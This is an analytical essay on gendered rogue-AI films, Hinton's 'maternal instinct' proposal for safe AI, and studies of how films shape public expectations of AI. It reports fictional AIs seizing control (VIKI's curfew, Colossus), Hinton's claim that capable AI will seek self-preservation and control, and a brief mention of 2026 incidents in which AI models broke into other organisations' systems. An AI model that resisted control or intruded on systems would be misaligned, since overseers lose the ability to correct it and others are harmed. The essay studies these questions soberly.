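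Gyuris notes VIKI's full lips, high forehead and regular features, which match a conventional idea of beauty, and argues that evil female AIs typically combine such beauty with a kind of power that films associate with men. VIKI cannot leave the headquarters, as if she were under house arrest, while the men around her move freely. She makes up for this with cameras, microphones and the NS-5s, which have tall, strong, masculine bodies. Susan Calvin is her opposite, a professional woman who cooperates with the company's male founders and whose knowledge supplies the weapon against VIKI, the nanites. Spooner injects them into VIKI's brain, which Gyuris sees as a violent penetration with sexual overtones, and male control returns.

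Gyuris is most convincing on the change in Spooner's position, which explains why being watched upsets him as much as being attacked. The claim that VIKI is fighting for her freedom is much weaker. Gyuris thinks she looks evil because the audience sees her revolt only from the men's side. But VIKI explains herself in two speeches, and she talks about protecting humanity, never about her confinement. She also puts everyone else under curfew, which makes her harder to defend as a freedom fighter. Spooner's fear isn't especially directed at women either. He hates robots because of what an NS-4 did at the river, and for most of the film he suspects Sonny and then Robertson, both male. Gyuris also hears "wicked" in the name VIKI, but it sounds more like Vicky, an ordinary woman's name.

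### VIKI with a man's voice

One way to test these readings is to imagine *I, Robot* unchanged except that VIKI has a man's voice, face, name and pronouns. This version is plausible because the character began as Hector.

The plot would be the same if the computer were male. It would still control the NS-5s through their update link and make the same argument from the First Law, and the same injection would destroy it. The film would lose the joke in which Spooner, surprised to learn that the computer is a "she", says he needs to get out more. Calvin would be the only woman with a major part, so nobody could contrast a cooperative woman with a rebellious one. The mystery might be weaker, because a calm male computer would remind many viewers of HAL and make them suspicious sooner.

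Making the machine male would change the plot of *Ex Machina* more than that of *I, Robot*, where gender is only part of how the machine is presented. Nathan designed Ava to attract Caleb, so with a male Ava he would need a different tester or a different kind of bait. The monstrous-feminine explains so much about *Ex Machina* because the plot depends on Ava's gender.

HAL and Colossus allow a rougher version of the test with existing films. Both have male voices and give orders as calmly as VIKI does, so polite, unhurried command is not particularly feminine. They also share much of what Gyuris finds in VIKI. When HAL reads lips, the people in charge of the ship become the ones being watched. HAL can't leave the ship, and Colossus is sealed inside a mountain. Bowman kills HAL by climbing into his brain and pulling it apart by hand while HAL begs him to stop. If HAL had a woman's voice, critics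 would very likely describe that scene as they describe VIKI's death.

Colossus even mothers Forbin. It watches him constantly, plans his meals and exercise, and comments on how he mixes his martini. VIKI never takes that much interest in anyone. Yet most people see Colossus as a tyrant, and hardly anyone would call it a mother.

This counts against explaining VIKI's behaviour by her gender, but it doesn't make her gender irrelevant. Audiences see her face and hear her voice, and the same order may sound different coming from a woman. Duyar reports that, according to some people, HAL led several technology companies to avoid male voices for their assistants. If they are right, a calm male machine may be more alarming than a female one. Researchers could test the effect of the voice by dubbing VIKI's scenes with a male and a female voice, showing each version to a random half of an audience,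 and asking how threatening and how justified the machine seemed.

### An experiment with gendered partners

The nearest evidence comes from *AI's assigned gender affects human-AI cooperation* (Bazazi, Karpus and Yasseri, 2025), a study in which 402 people in the United Kingdom played the Prisoner's Dilemma online. In this game, two players choose simultaneously whether to cooperate. Both do better if they both cooperate than if neither does, but each can gain more by defecting while the other cooperates. Participants saw an icon and a line of text describing their partner as a human or an AI bot, and as male, female, non-binary or without a gender.

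Participants also predicted what their partner would do, which helps show why they defected. Someone who defects while expecting cooperation is exploiting the partner, but a person who expects the partner to defect may only be distrustful.

People cooperated most with partners labelled female (58.6% of the time) and least with those labelled male (39.7%). Exploitation was the motive for 48.6% of defections against female partners, compared with 18.4% against male partners. So although people cooperated more with female partners, they also exploited them nearly twice as often, in about 20% of games (0.414 × 0.486) compared with about 11% for male partners (0.603 × 0.184). They defected out of distrust in about 21% of games with female partners and 49% of games with male ones.

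These figures combine human and AI partners, but the pattern was similar for each. People cooperated with 55% of female AI partners and 40% of male ones. They exploited female AI partners most often. Bazazi and colleagues write in their summary that people distrusted male AI more than male humans, but in their detailed results people distrusted male humans most often.

The experiment makes it plausible that a gender label alone changes what people expect from a machine, which critics who use the swap test only assume. Applying the result to films is speculative. If people expect a female machine to be cooperative, VIKI's betrayal might shock them more than HAL's, or they might be slower to suspect her. But the partners in the game were labels without a face, a voice or a personality, and they had as much power as the participant, whereas a forceful AI has far more. Each game was a single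 round, so nobody could build up trust and then lose it. Participants were also making choices for themselves, not judging a character in a story. And since they showed the same biases towards human partners, the results are not evidence that films caused those biases.

### Hinton's maternal AI

At the Ai4 industry conference in Las Vegas in August 2025, the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work that led to today's AI, proposed a mother as the model for a safe machine. Egan's *The ‘godfather of AI’ reveals the only way humanity can survive* reports his argument that any smart AI will soon adopt two instrumental goals, staying alive and getting more control. Hinton said that keeping such systems submissive won't work once they are much cleverer than people. The only case he knows of in which a more intelligent being lets a less intelligent one control it is a mother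 with her baby. He therefore thinks developers should build "maternal instincts" into AI so that it cares about people even when it no longer has to obey them.

Rogelberg (2025), in *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies should imbue AI models*, describes this as giving AI the qualities of traditional femininity. Hinton's argument doesn't depend on that interpretation, since a devoted father would serve equally well. Hinton adds that most machines with a maternal instinct would not want to lose it, because they would not want people to die. Zhao (2025) reports that Hinton thinks this would hold even for an AI that could rewrite its own code, and that he expects the heads of technology companies to resist the idea because they assume that humans must stay in charge. Hinton has also suggested, in the University of Toronto's *How should we live with AI?*, that a maternal AI could protect people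 from other systems that don't care about them.

Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist and friend of Hinton's, told CNN that this framing was wrong. She wants AI that preserves human dignity and agency. Emmett Shear, who briefly ran OpenAI, prefers collaborative relationships between people and AI. Other critics object to the maternal metaphor. TechCentral.ie cites the philosopher Paul Thagard, who argues that maternal care in humans depends on chemistry and physiology that computers lack. He says a machine could at best simulate that care, and might stop when its incentives changed. Futurism's *Mommy Issues* quotes the journalist Chelsea Conaboy, who argues that men constructed the idea of maternal instinct to sell an image of what mothers should be.

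Thagard's point is weaker than it looks, because a machine could protect people reliably without feeling anything. Conaboy's is a good reason to choose another word, but parents do often put their children first, whatever the cause. Li's objection is the most serious, because a baby controls its mother only in a narrow sense. It can make her get up at night, but she decides where it lives, what it eats and when it goes out. In the same talk, Hinton warned about this gap in ability by comparing AI's future power over people to that of an adult bribing a three-year-old with sweets. Good mothers also expect their children to grow up and run their own lives, and the proposal has no obvious equivalent. A machine that loved people but never trusted them to run their own affairs would resemble Mother in *I Am Mother*, or a more affectionate version of VIKI.

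Hinton admitted that he didn't know how to build such a machine, and asked in November 2025 whether work had begun, he answered "Not really." Balogh (2026) has since tried a small version in *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal*. Balogh argues that a machine must be a child before it can be a mother, so he has one neural network, the mother, teach another, the child, to care about third parties. In the simulated world, people get thirsty and ask for water, which may be poisoned, while the child earns rewards for a task of its own. Balogh tests whether the child keeps helping people after the mother is gone and its own task offers a larger reward.

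Balogh gives every action a score between 0 and 1 for how acceptable its consequences are to the people it affects. The network may choose only among actions that score at least one half, however large its own reward for the others. A simple penalty for causing harm isn't enough, because a network that loses 10 points for harm but gains 11 for ignoring a thirsty person will ignore the person. The score also covers later consequences. With poisoned water and two steps left, doing nothing harms nobody immediately, but it leaves too little time to fetch clean water, so the network has to replace the water at once. In tests with protected networks, the child completed 270 conversations without a harmful word and caused no avoidable harm in 486 episodes.

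When an action affects several people, Balogh's network uses the lowest of their scores instead of adding them up. Unlike VIKI, it could not injure a few people to benefit many as long as some option was acceptable to everyone. VIKI would reply that no such option exists, because people will die in wars if she does nothing. Balogh's rule then permits whichever action has the highest score, so a machine that predicted bad enough outcomes might still be able to justify a curfew. The guarantees also hold only in a tiny world whose 27 kinds of situation Balogh specified in advance. He has no general result on whether the child would choose to keep its care if it could remove it, as Hinton expects his mothers to do.

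## How a film can shape what people imagine and expect

Critics have written at length about what *Ex Machina* and *I, Robot* mean, but few have asked ordinary viewers what they took away. A film could affect what viewers can imagine happening, what they expect to happen, or whether they are for or against something, such as robots in hospitals. Someone may be able to describe Skynet's war in detail, consider it absurd and still want a household robot. Someone else may never have pictured a takeover but expect to lose their job to AI. People who mention *The Terminator* whenever AI comes up have therefore shown that they can imagine a machine uprising, but not that they expect or fear one.

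### Four ways a film might have an effect

According to cultivation theory, long exposure to repeated media themes moves people's picture of the world towards those themes. George Gerbner and four colleagues, who studied American television, explain the theory in a chapter of Bryant and Zillmann's *Media Effects* (2002). They look for patterns that recur across programmes and differ from real life. They then ask people about real life and compare the answers of heavy and light viewers who are otherwise similar. On television, for example, at least half of the characters are involved in violence in any week, while fewer than 1% of Americans are victims of violent crime in a year. Heavy viewers tend to overestimate how many people are involved in violence. Gerbner and colleagues think that even viewers who say they can tell fiction from reality absorb such "facts".

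The effect is small. The typical correlation between television viewing and beliefs is about 0.10, so differences in viewing account for about 1% of the variation in people's answers (0.10²). Gerbner and colleagues reply that a small shift across a whole population can decide an election, and that comparing light and heavy viewers understates the effect because light viewers also watch a lot of television and live in the same culture. The correlation also doesn't show whether television makes people fearful or fearful people watch more television. Gerbner and colleagues consider it misleading to ask which comes first, since people are born into a world with television, but that doesn't answer the question.

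Cultivation theory predicts that people who have watched hostile machines on screen for years will expect more hostility from real ones, and that no single film will have much effect. This use goes beyond the theory's original scope, since Gerbner and colleagues developed it for television as a whole, not for one kind of story.

A single film could have more influence if viewers become absorbed in its story, which psychologists call narrative transportation. The psychologists Melanie Green and Timothy Brock proposed in 2000 that absorbed people argue with a story less and so accept its claims more easily. The effect should depend on how absorbed viewers are, not on how many hours they watch. Knowing that a story is invented may not protect them much, because people seem to become about as absorbed in fiction as in fact. *Learning From Fiction* (2009), which applies psychological research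 to new technologies, argues that fiction can affect which developments people think most likely and how they weigh the risks. But transportation theory doesn't specify which of a film's claims viewers will accept. An absorbed viewer of *Ex Machina* could come away believing that AI is dangerous or that it is wrong to lock up a conscious machine.

A third possibility is that films supply the examples people use when they judge what is likely. People often estimate how common something is by how easily they can think of an example, which psychologists call the availability heuristic. *Processes and Effects in the Construction of Social Reality* describes a study that timed people's answers. Those who watched more television gave higher estimates and answered faster, as they would if examples from television came to mind easily. L. J. Shrum, who has done much of the research on this idea, argues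 that people making these estimates don't consider where their examples came from. But Busselle (1997) found no relationship between how much television people watched and how easily they could recall examples, although people who recalled examples more easily did seem to give higher estimates.

Nobody has a real AI takeover to remember, so people have few examples other than those in films. If the availability account is right, films should lose influence as people gain experience of real AI.

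The last route is through conversation. *Science fiction fears* (Hughes and Kitzinger, 2008) found that people often use a title as shorthand, saying "Frankenstein" instead of explaining their worry about scientists who create life. People can do this without a film having changed their beliefs. Film titles should therefore come up often even among people who think the films are silly, so counting mentions exaggerates how much films affect expectations. Shorthand could still affect what people talk about, because anyone can refer to a robot uprising in one word, but no equally famous film title describes a society that gradually hands over its decisions to AI.

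### Sixty students in Budapest

In *Envisioning AI futures*, Vicsek and Pinter (2026) studied imagination and expectation separately. They interviewed 60 undergraduates aged 19 to 23 in Budapest, 30 before ChatGPT came out (October 2021 to April 2022) and 30 after (October 2024 to February 2025). None studied science, technology, engineering or mathematics or worked in IT, and only 15 said they liked science fiction.

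The interviews lasted between half an hour and an hour. The students said what AI and robots brought to mind, then imagined a very good and a very bad long-term future with these technologies, however unlikely. In a separate part of the interview, they said what they actually expected. Vicsek and Pinter also checked what students said about themselves against the transcripts. For instance, if a student said good futures were easier to imagine, the researchers looked at which future the student had described more fully.

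Fifty of the 60 students brought up science fiction without being asked, including seven of the eight (88%) who said it had not influenced them. Vicsek and Pinter suggest that people who feel unaffected by science fiction may still draw on it. That is plausible, but 43 of the other 52 students (83%) also brought it up, so mentioning science fiction did not indicate whether a student felt influenced by it. The seven may have been using films only as shorthand, in which case they could have been right that science fiction had not influenced them.

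The students easily imagined bad futures. Many thought first of *The Terminator*, and others of *The Matrix* or the television series *Black Mirror*. About a third of the students gave a title instead of a description, including one who answered, "Like the Matrix!" Others described uprisings, machine dictatorships or people with nothing useful left to do. One pictured a burning world and a civil war between humans and robots, and thought the image probably came from a film whose title he didn't know.

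Students' descriptions of good futures were mostly brief and general. They mentioned better healthcare and education, safer countries, and robots that cook and wash the dishes. The most common theme by far was an easier life. The only hopeful examples from science fiction were a few references to *Star Wars*, *Elysium* and *Her*. Some students did describe a good future in detail, using their own ideas, games, news about current AI, or the pleasant early scenes of films in which things later go wrong.

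More than half of the students said the bad future was easier to talk about. A smaller group said the good future was easier, but Vicsek and Pinter suspect some of them of wishful thinking. One said he could imagine the good future more easily because he thought it more likely and wanted it to happen.

### The imagination gap

Vicsek and Pinter call this difference the AI futures "imagination gap". They say people can picture bad futures with AI more easily than good ones because there are many ready-made stories about bad ones, especially in science fiction. The interviews are good evidence that these students had such a gap, but weaker evidence that films caused it.

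Trouble may be easier to describe than contentment, whatever the subject. The Royal Society's *Portrayals and perceptions of AI and why they matter* (2018) says that a story about a perfect world is dull because nothing goes wrong in it, and one of the Budapest students made a similar point. If that is the main reason, the students might have struggled to imagine good futures even if there were no rogue AI films. Researchers could test this by asking people to imagine good and bad futures for a technology that rarely appears in films. If the good futures were just as much harder to imagine, films would probably not be the main cause. Vicsek and Pinter did not make this comparison.

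Students lacked hopeful material even though, by Parris's count, about half of the AI characters in films are not villains. A likeable robot shows how one machine might behave, which is little help to someone trying to describe a good society, and the world around it is often terrible. R2-D2 is loyal and helpful, but *Star Wars* is set during a war. One student even used *WALL-E*, whose hero is a lovable robot, to describe a bad future in which people sit at home all day feeling useless.

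The good futures were also much smaller in scale. In the bad ones, conscious machines rose up and civilisation collapsed, while the good ones often involved little more than a better smart home. Most of the students couldn't imagine a society that was organised differently and better.

Vicsek and Pinter think this matters politically, because people who can't describe a future they want can only react to harms. They recommend "backcasting", in which a group agrees on a desirable future and works backwards to find the steps to reach it. They cite an exercise in which AI experts developed a detailed vision of AI that serves well-being, nature and justice. That is encouraging, but the people who struggled in the interviews were not experts. Vicsek and Pinter also didn't test whether people with a clear picture of a good future do more to bring it about, and people can support safety rules without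 having a utopia in mind.

### What the students expected

The futures the students expected were much less dramatic than the ones they imagined. Six called science fiction entirely unrealistic and two called it highly realistic. Most of the others thought films exaggerate real problems. One said they contain "a little bit of truth" but are "terribly amplified". These students typically had a milder worry, such as people depending too much on machines, and rejected the idea of a war. Students who thought something like a film scenario might happen often placed it 100 to 200 years away. They thought modest improvements, such as robots that help around the house, were more achievable.

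This counts against the simplest version of the availability account, in which people expect whatever comes to mind most easily. The students didn't expect the uprisings they thought of, and seem to have noticed that their examples came from films and corrected for it. One said she had first thought of *The Matrix* and *Blade Runner*, but on reflection didn't expect anything like them. The correction may have been incomplete, since someone who starts from human extinction and tones it down could still end up more worried than someone who starts from a robot vacuum cleaner. But nobody knows what these students would have expected if they had never heard of the films.

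People can easily accept a danger they place two centuries away without doing anything about it. Vicsek and Pinter worry that films draw attention to remote uprisings and away from current problems such as biased algorithms and lost jobs. The students' dates were impressions rather than forecasts based on evidence about AI. The last interviews took place in February 2025, before the incidents of 2026 in which models from Anthropic and OpenAI broke into other organisations' systems, so students might choose nearer dates now.

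A few students found the films' portrayals of AI so negative that they became more positive about it, which Vicsek and Pinter call a boomerang effect. Cultivation theory predicts the opposite, but only as a weak average tendency, which allows for exceptions. The boomerang effect also makes a film's influence harder to measure, because if some viewers become more fearful and others less so, the average may hardly change even though the film affected many people.

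Films also seem to influence people who haven't watched them. One student said, "I haven't seen Terminator, and even I am influenced by it." Another, who didn't watch science fiction, knew about machine takeovers from other people and from internet jokes. News coverage probably contributes, since the Royal Society found that many British news outlets use the Terminator to illustrate stories about AI safety. Comparing people who have and haven't seen a film could therefore miss much of its influence, because both groups know the story. This also makes the claim harder to test, since few unaffected people are left for comparison.

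Students in the second round seemed to rely less on films. In the first round, in 2021–22, several students said they had only used assistants such as Siri, which they didn't consider real AI, and science fiction was often their main source of ideas about AI's future. By 2024–25, many had used ChatGPT or the image generator Midjourney, and students talked more about misinformation, jobs and unfair automated decisions. The common assumption that a machine could not be truly creative had largely disappeared, and some students worried that AI was already moving into the arts. Using AI showed some students how much the films exaggerated, while others thought the films might not be so far-fetched if ChatGPT could already hold a fluent conversation.

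The availability account predicts this shift, because the students now had real examples to draw on. But the two rounds involved different people, so the study can't show that anyone changed their mind. Vicsek and Pinter describe the change but don't report the number of film references in each round. With 30 students in each round, even a difference of 20 percentage points could be due to chance.

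The sample is also too narrow to represent the public. All 60 students were young, educated and living in one city, and Vicsek and Pinter note that such people may fear AI less than others do. The researchers think the patterns may extend beyond this group because the same themes kept recurring, but students of similar age and education could easily share themes that other people don't. The Hungarian setting may be less of a limitation, since the students mentioned no Hungarian science fiction and the films they did mention were mostly from Hollywood. The interviews are most useful for showing how people reason about films, including reactions that a questionnaire might miss. Finding out how common those reactions are in the population, or how much a film changes anyone's beliefs, requires surveys and experiments.

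### Do audiences know fiction from forecast?

The media researcher Jenny Kitzinger thinks scientists and officials underestimate audiences. In *Questioning the sci-fi alibi* (2010), she examined how they blame science fiction for public resistance to new technologies, and found little strong evidence for many of their claims. She argues that this "sci-fi alibi" lets scientists and officials dismiss people's concerns as irrational without answering them.

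Her earlier work with Emma Hughes shows why she is sceptical. Hughes and Kitzinger ran 20 discussion groups with 133 people in England and Wales about genetically modified (GM) crops, stem cell research and cloning, and nanotechnology (engineering at a tiny scale). The participants named more than 40 relevant books and films. Most said they could tell fact from fiction. They also understood why things go wrong in films, and one remarked that a film about clones who all turned out nice would not sell many tickets.

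Science fiction does not seem to have been the main cause of participants' fears, because the technology they associated most with it, nanotechnology, worried them least. Many knew nanotechnology only from fiction. GM crops worried them most, although they could think of hardly any fiction about such crops and some resorted to "Jack and the Beanstalk". Their objections concerned corporate power, food safety, and earlier scandals such as mad cow disease. Three technologies are too few to show that fiction calms people, but the comparison does show that a technology can alarm the public without the influence of films.

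Only one of the 20 groups clearly confused fiction with fact. Its members had never heard of stem cell research and guessed that it was about plant stems. They knew about cloning mainly from films, so they assumed that a human clone would be the same age as the original and think the same thoughts. After the researcher explained the science, they concluded that films had misled them and asked for scientists to educate people like them. This suggests that films influence people most when they know little else about a subject. That fits the finding that people in Budapest relied more on science fiction before ChatGPT.

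Participants were also more willing to believe the hopeful parts of science fiction than the frightening ones. They laughed at swarms of murderous tiny robots, but pointed out that *Star Trek* had mobile phones before real people did. Discussing *I, Robot*, a young woman in a group of teenagers mentioned robots taking over but dwelt on a car that parks itself, an idea several others in the group liked. The self-parking car seems to have impressed her more than VIKI's beauty, voice and claim to rule, which critics have written about at length.

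The Budapest interviews support Kitzinger on expectations, since only two of the 60 students thought science fiction highly realistic. They also support Hughes and Kitzinger's warning about their own participants, that people who say they are immune to fiction may partly be trying to seem sophisticated. Vicsek and Pinter go further on imagination, since knowing that *The Terminator* is fiction doesn't give anyone a good future to picture instead. Kitzinger's work doesn't rule this out, because she and Hughes also treat fiction as something people think with. Pintér (2026) likewise concludes in a separate review of the research, *A sci-fi MI- és robotképeinek társadalmi hatása* ("The Social Impact of AI and Robot Representations in Science Fiction"), that the influence on ordinary people is complex and depends heavily on context.

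The British groups found plenty of hope in science fiction, while the Budapest students found very little. Age may partly explain the difference, since some of the British participants had seen inventions from old films become real. The questions also differed. The British participants praised particular inventions, such as phones and medical treatments, whereas the students had to describe a whole future. When the students were hopeful, they too thought mostly of particular inventions, such as robots that do the housework.

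## What surveys and experiments have measured

Only an experiment can show convincingly that a film changed what people believe, and researchers have run very few experiments involving the machines portrayed in films. Most of these experiments measured whether people like, support or oppose the technology, not whether they expect it to take over. Surveys are more common, but they can easily make films look more or less influential than they are.

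### What would show that a film changes a belief

To find out whether a film causes a belief, researchers need to compare people who saw it with similar people who did not. The most reliable method is to randomly assign people to watch either that film or a different one. Before the viewing, the two groups differ only by chance, so if they are large and their beliefs differ afterwards, the film is the likely reason. Surveying both groups again some weeks later shows whether the difference lasts.

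A survey can show only that viewing and belief are correlated. People choose what they watch, and the interests that draw someone to science fiction may also affect what they think of robots. Suppose half the population are technology enthusiasts, of whom 80% watch a lot of robot films and 80% like robots. Among everyone else, 20% watch a lot of robot films and 40% like robots. Even if the films never changed anyone's mind, a survey would find that 72% of frequent viewers like robots (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.4), compared with 48% of other people, because most frequent viewers are enthusiasts.

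A hidden factor can also conceal a real effect. If films made people more afraid of robots but mainly attracted people who already liked robots, the two could cancel out. Researchers can adjust only for characteristics they have measured, such as age and education. *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative*, which compares American opinion in 2024 and 2025, reports that people were most concerned about AI's unintended consequences. This matches the media's growing attention to the dangers of AI, but the researchers leave open whether the coverage causes the concern.

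### Experiments with a film, pictures and a label

Only one of these experiments used a whole film, and the robot in it was friendly. In *Meaning Through Fiction*, Appel, Krause and colleagues randomly assigned 56 students to watch one of two science fiction films from 2012. *Robot and Frank* is about an ageing jewel thief with mild dementia and his service robot. *Safety Not Guaranteed* is about journalists who investigate the inventor of a time machine, and does not involve robots. The two groups found their films equally absorbing. Right after the film and again about two weeks later, the students rated how clearly they understood what service robots could do for elderly people, how well such robots fitted their own principles, and how willing they would be to use one.

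Watching *Robot and Frank* gave students a clearer idea of service robots. They scored a full point higher on a five-point scale at first and 0.97 points higher two weeks later. But the film did not make them significantly more willing to use a service robot. Their willingness scores were 0.16 points higher at first and 0.12 points higher later, and if the film had no effect, chance would produce differences at least that large more than half the time (p = .54 and p = .65).

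Appel and colleagues nevertheless conclude that science fiction leads to greater acceptance of new technology. They base this on an indirect effect. The film made the idea of a service robot clearer by 1.00 point. Each extra point of clarity went with a 0.38-point rise in how well robots fitted students' view of themselves, and each extra point of fit went with a 0.79-point rise in willingness. Multiplying the three figures gives a statistically significant indirect effect of 0.30 points on willingness.

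The researchers randomised which film students saw but not how well robots fitted their principles, so only the first link in the chain is experimental. Students who already liked the idea of robots would probably report both a good fit and more willingness, whatever they had watched. The chain is also only part of the film's effect. The total effect was 0.16 points, of which 0.03 did not pass through either measure, so the remaining routes must have lowered willingness by about 0.17. Appel and colleagues suggest this is because understanding a technology better can also put people off it.

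The experiment was too small to rule out a modest effect. With about 28 people in each group, it had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about three quarters of a standard deviation, which would be a large effect for one film. Effects in cultivation research are typically about a fifth of a standard deviation, and detecting one that small would require about 400 people in each group. The film also featured a kindly service robot, so the experiment provides little evidence about the effects of rogue AI in film. Appel and colleagues accept that a film in which technology is a dangerous result of human hubris might have a more negative effect.

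Two related experiments used written stories. In one, people who read a short story about a robot found the robot less eerie than did people who read a leaflet about it. In the other, readers used information from fantastic stories to answer questions about the real world, but less than they used information from stories in familiar settings. Strange settings may help people keep fiction separate from fact, which would limit what they take from a film about killer robots.

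*Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI* (Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues, 2021) used still pictures instead of a film, which allowed a much larger sample. In March 2020, the researchers gave 1,936 American adults a definition of AI. Each participant also read a sentence about AI improving lives, a sentence warning that it "could spell the end of humanity", both sentences, or neither. They were shown pictures of the assistants Alexa and Siri, two real personal robots, or menacing film AIs (the Skynet logo with a Terminator, and Ultron from *Avengers: Age of Ultron*), or no pictures. Participants then said how much they supported developing AI, funding research on it and banning it. The researchers combined the answers into a score from 0 to 4, with higher scores meaning more support for AI.

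The pictures alone made no significant difference (p = .25) and accounted for 0.2% of the variation in support. The texts had a small effect. Average support was 2.59 among people who read the hopeful sentence and 2.41 among those who read the warning, though neither group differed significantly from people who read no extra text (2.50). The effect of a picture also depended slightly on the text beside it, an interaction that accounted for about 1% of the variation. Support was lowest (2.22) among people who saw the film AIs with the warning and highest (2.70) among those who saw Alexa and Siri with the hopeful sentence.

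The two groups also read different texts, so the gap of about half a point between them can't be attributed to the film pictures alone. With 16 combinations and about 120 people in each, chance alone would typically produce a gap of about 0.3 points between the highest and lowest groups. But the highest and lowest groups were ones whose picture and text matched, as expected if pictures reinforce words. The most reasonable conclusion is that a picture of a Terminator does little by itself but may slightly strengthen a written warning.

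The pictures also only reminded participants of films that most Americans already knew about, so Bingaman and colleagues could not compare people who knew the story with people who did not.

Campaigners for a ban on autonomous weapons call them "killer robots", and opponents of a ban accuse the campaigners of using popular culture to frighten the public. In *Does Science Fiction Affect Political Fact?* (2018), which they summarise in Good Authority, the political scientists Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter tested whether verbal reminders of science fiction affect opinions of these weapons. They asked a representative sample of 1,000 Americans what they thought of autonomous weapons and which popular science fiction films and series they had seen. They varied whether the questions used the term "killer robots", and asked half the participants about films first to remind them of science fiction.

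Neither the label nor the order of the questions significantly affected opposition to the weapons across the whole sample. Carpenter had earlier found that calling the campaign the "Campaign to Stop Killer Robots" did not change support for it either, and she concluded that people fear the weapons themselves rather than the name.

The exception was people who had seen a lot of science fiction. They were more opposed to autonomous weapons, and more so if they answered the film questions first. The summary describes this effect as strong but gives no figure. The link between viewing and opposition is only a correlation, because participants were not randomly assigned to watch more or less science fiction. The effect of question order is experimental, and suggests that reminding fans of science fiction increases their opposition. It needs repeating, because an effect that appears in a small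 subgroup but not in the whole sample is more likely to be a fluke.

Young and Carpenter conclude that killer robot fiction has no significant effect on the general population. Their experiment supports a narrower claim, that a label and a list of titles have no detectable effect on most people. It could not show how much the films had already influenced people's opinions. Participants' explanations are better evidence that the films aren't the main cause of opposition to letting machines decide whom to kill. Few opponents mentioned science fiction, and most gave philosophical, ethical or tactical reasons.

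### Surveys of people who watch more

In *Exposure to Cinematic Depictions of Robots and Attitudes Towards Them*, Riek, Adams and Robinson (2011) asked 287 people which of 12 robot films they had seen, and measured their negative attitudes towards robots. The more films people had seen, the less negative they were (r = −.281), a relationship that accounts for about 8% of the variation in attitudes. If rogue AI films frighten people, the relationship should run the other way, unless those who saw more films liked robots more to begin with.

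Three films with likeable robots, *Bicentennial Man*, *Moon* and *WALL-E*, were each independently linked to more positive attitudes towards robots, though each accounted for less than 2% of the variation. None of the films the researchers classed as negative, including *The Terminator*, *2001*, *Metropolis* and *I, Robot*, had a significant link in either direction. Riek and colleagues point out that people who enjoy science fiction may already be interested in technology, which could explain the whole result. Nearly half the participants were hardly typical of the public, since they were attending an elaborate *Blade Runner* event in London. They filled in the questionnaire there, just before entering a room with a real robot.

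This is consistent with the finding that keen fans are more opposed to autonomous weapons, because someone can want a robot to do housework and still object to an armed one.

Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues (2022), in *Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence*, came closer to causal evidence by questioning the same people twice. They re-interviewed 1,205 of the 1,936 participants from the picture experiment about six months later. They checked whether people who watched more science fiction in March had become more or less supportive of AI by the autumn than others who started with the same level of support. This makes it less likely that people's earlier attitudes explain the result. Science fiction viewing made no significant difference. Each step up the viewing scale predicted a change of only 0.02 points in support.

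But the method can detect only what changed in those six months. Someone who had watched films about killer machines for thirty years may have formed an opinion long before March 2020, and a few more films may not have changed it.

Viewing did predict support in combination with other habits. Among people who regularly followed technology news, the model predicted support of 2.89 for science fiction fans and 2.30 for people who did not watch it. Among fans, it predicted support of 1.77 for those who regularly talked about technology with family, friends or colleagues and 2.65 for those who never did. Brewer and colleagues suggest that the news, which was mostly positive about AI, made menacing films seem far-fetched, while conversation favoured the more dramatic stories. Both explanations are plausible, but the researchers did not record what these people read or talked about. Adding these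 combinations, and a third that did not involve films, increased the variation in people's answers that the model explained by less than one percentage point.

People in the first interview also said what came to mind first when they thought about AI. Science fiction came up in 203 answers (11%), including 35 (under 2% of all answers) that mentioned the Terminator or Skynet and 15 that mentioned *I, Robot* or its star. Science fiction came up far more often in Vicsek and Pinter's Budapest interviews, but those students had up to an hour to mention it. Americans who thought first of science fiction were not significantly less supportive of AI than other people, which suggests that mentioning a film is a poor sign of someone's attitude to AI.

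Of the large surveys, the one in *Public understanding of artificial intelligence through entertainment media* (Nader, Toprac and colleagues, 2022) came closest to measuring belief in an AI takeover. In the spring of 2020, the researchers asked 1,222 people in the United States to select the things that AI can do from a list, and 228 of them (19%) selected "take over the world". People who said they got information about AI from entertainment were no more likely to select it than those who relied on other sources. Those who selected it did not necessarily expect a takeover, since they could think AI capable of one but very unlikely to attempt it.

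Nader and colleagues report that people who thought entertainment media represent AI realistically were 1.3 times as likely to believe that AI could take over the world. In their published counts, 108 of the 455 people who found the media realistic held this belief (24%), compared with 33 of the 175 who found them unrealistic (19%). Chance alone would produce a gap this large about one time in five. The researchers give a much smaller probability (p = .005), but their test may have included people who neither agreed nor disagreed that the media are realistic.

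Even if the link is real, it doesn't show that films caused the belief, because someone who already thinks a takeover is possible has a good reason to call *The Terminator* realistic. Finding the media realistic also doesn't mean fearing AI. Among people with a definite view of AI's future, 83% of those who found the media realistic were optimistic, compared with 64% of those who did not.

Just over half of American respondents (51%) called the portrayal of AI in *I, Robot* realistic, compared with 35% for the *Terminator* series and 29% for *The Matrix*. The question covered each film's AI as a whole, so some people who called *I, Robot* realistic may have been thinking of Sonny or of robots that carry the shopping, rather than VIKI's plan.

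### When people report their own influences

Another method is to ask people directly whether films have influenced them. Negi, Negi and colleagues (2026) asked 151 students at the Central University of Jammu, in India, whether science fiction films had a significant impact on views of AI, and 53.6% agreed while 13.9% strongly agreed. *Shaping Machines in Our Image*, their paper, describes this combined 67.5% as students who acknowledge the films as a primary influence on their views, but the question did not ask for a primary influence, and the students did not compare films with news, teachers or their own use of AI. Two thirds of them were studying computer science or electronics, so they had other sources of information.

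Some answers also suggest that the question was too easy to agree with. Twenty-one students said they never watched science fiction films, but only eight of the 151 disagreed that the films had an impact, so at least 13 of those who never watched them agreed or chose the neutral answer. Films could have influenced them indirectly, but people also tend to agree with a vague statement that sounds reasonable.

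The students' concern about AI surpassing human control averaged 2.82 out of 5, well below their concern about unethical uses of AI (3.57). It is hard to tell how worried they were, because on the scale Negi and colleagues used, 2 means "concerned" and 3 means "neutral". Whatever influence the films had, loss of control was not the students' main worry.

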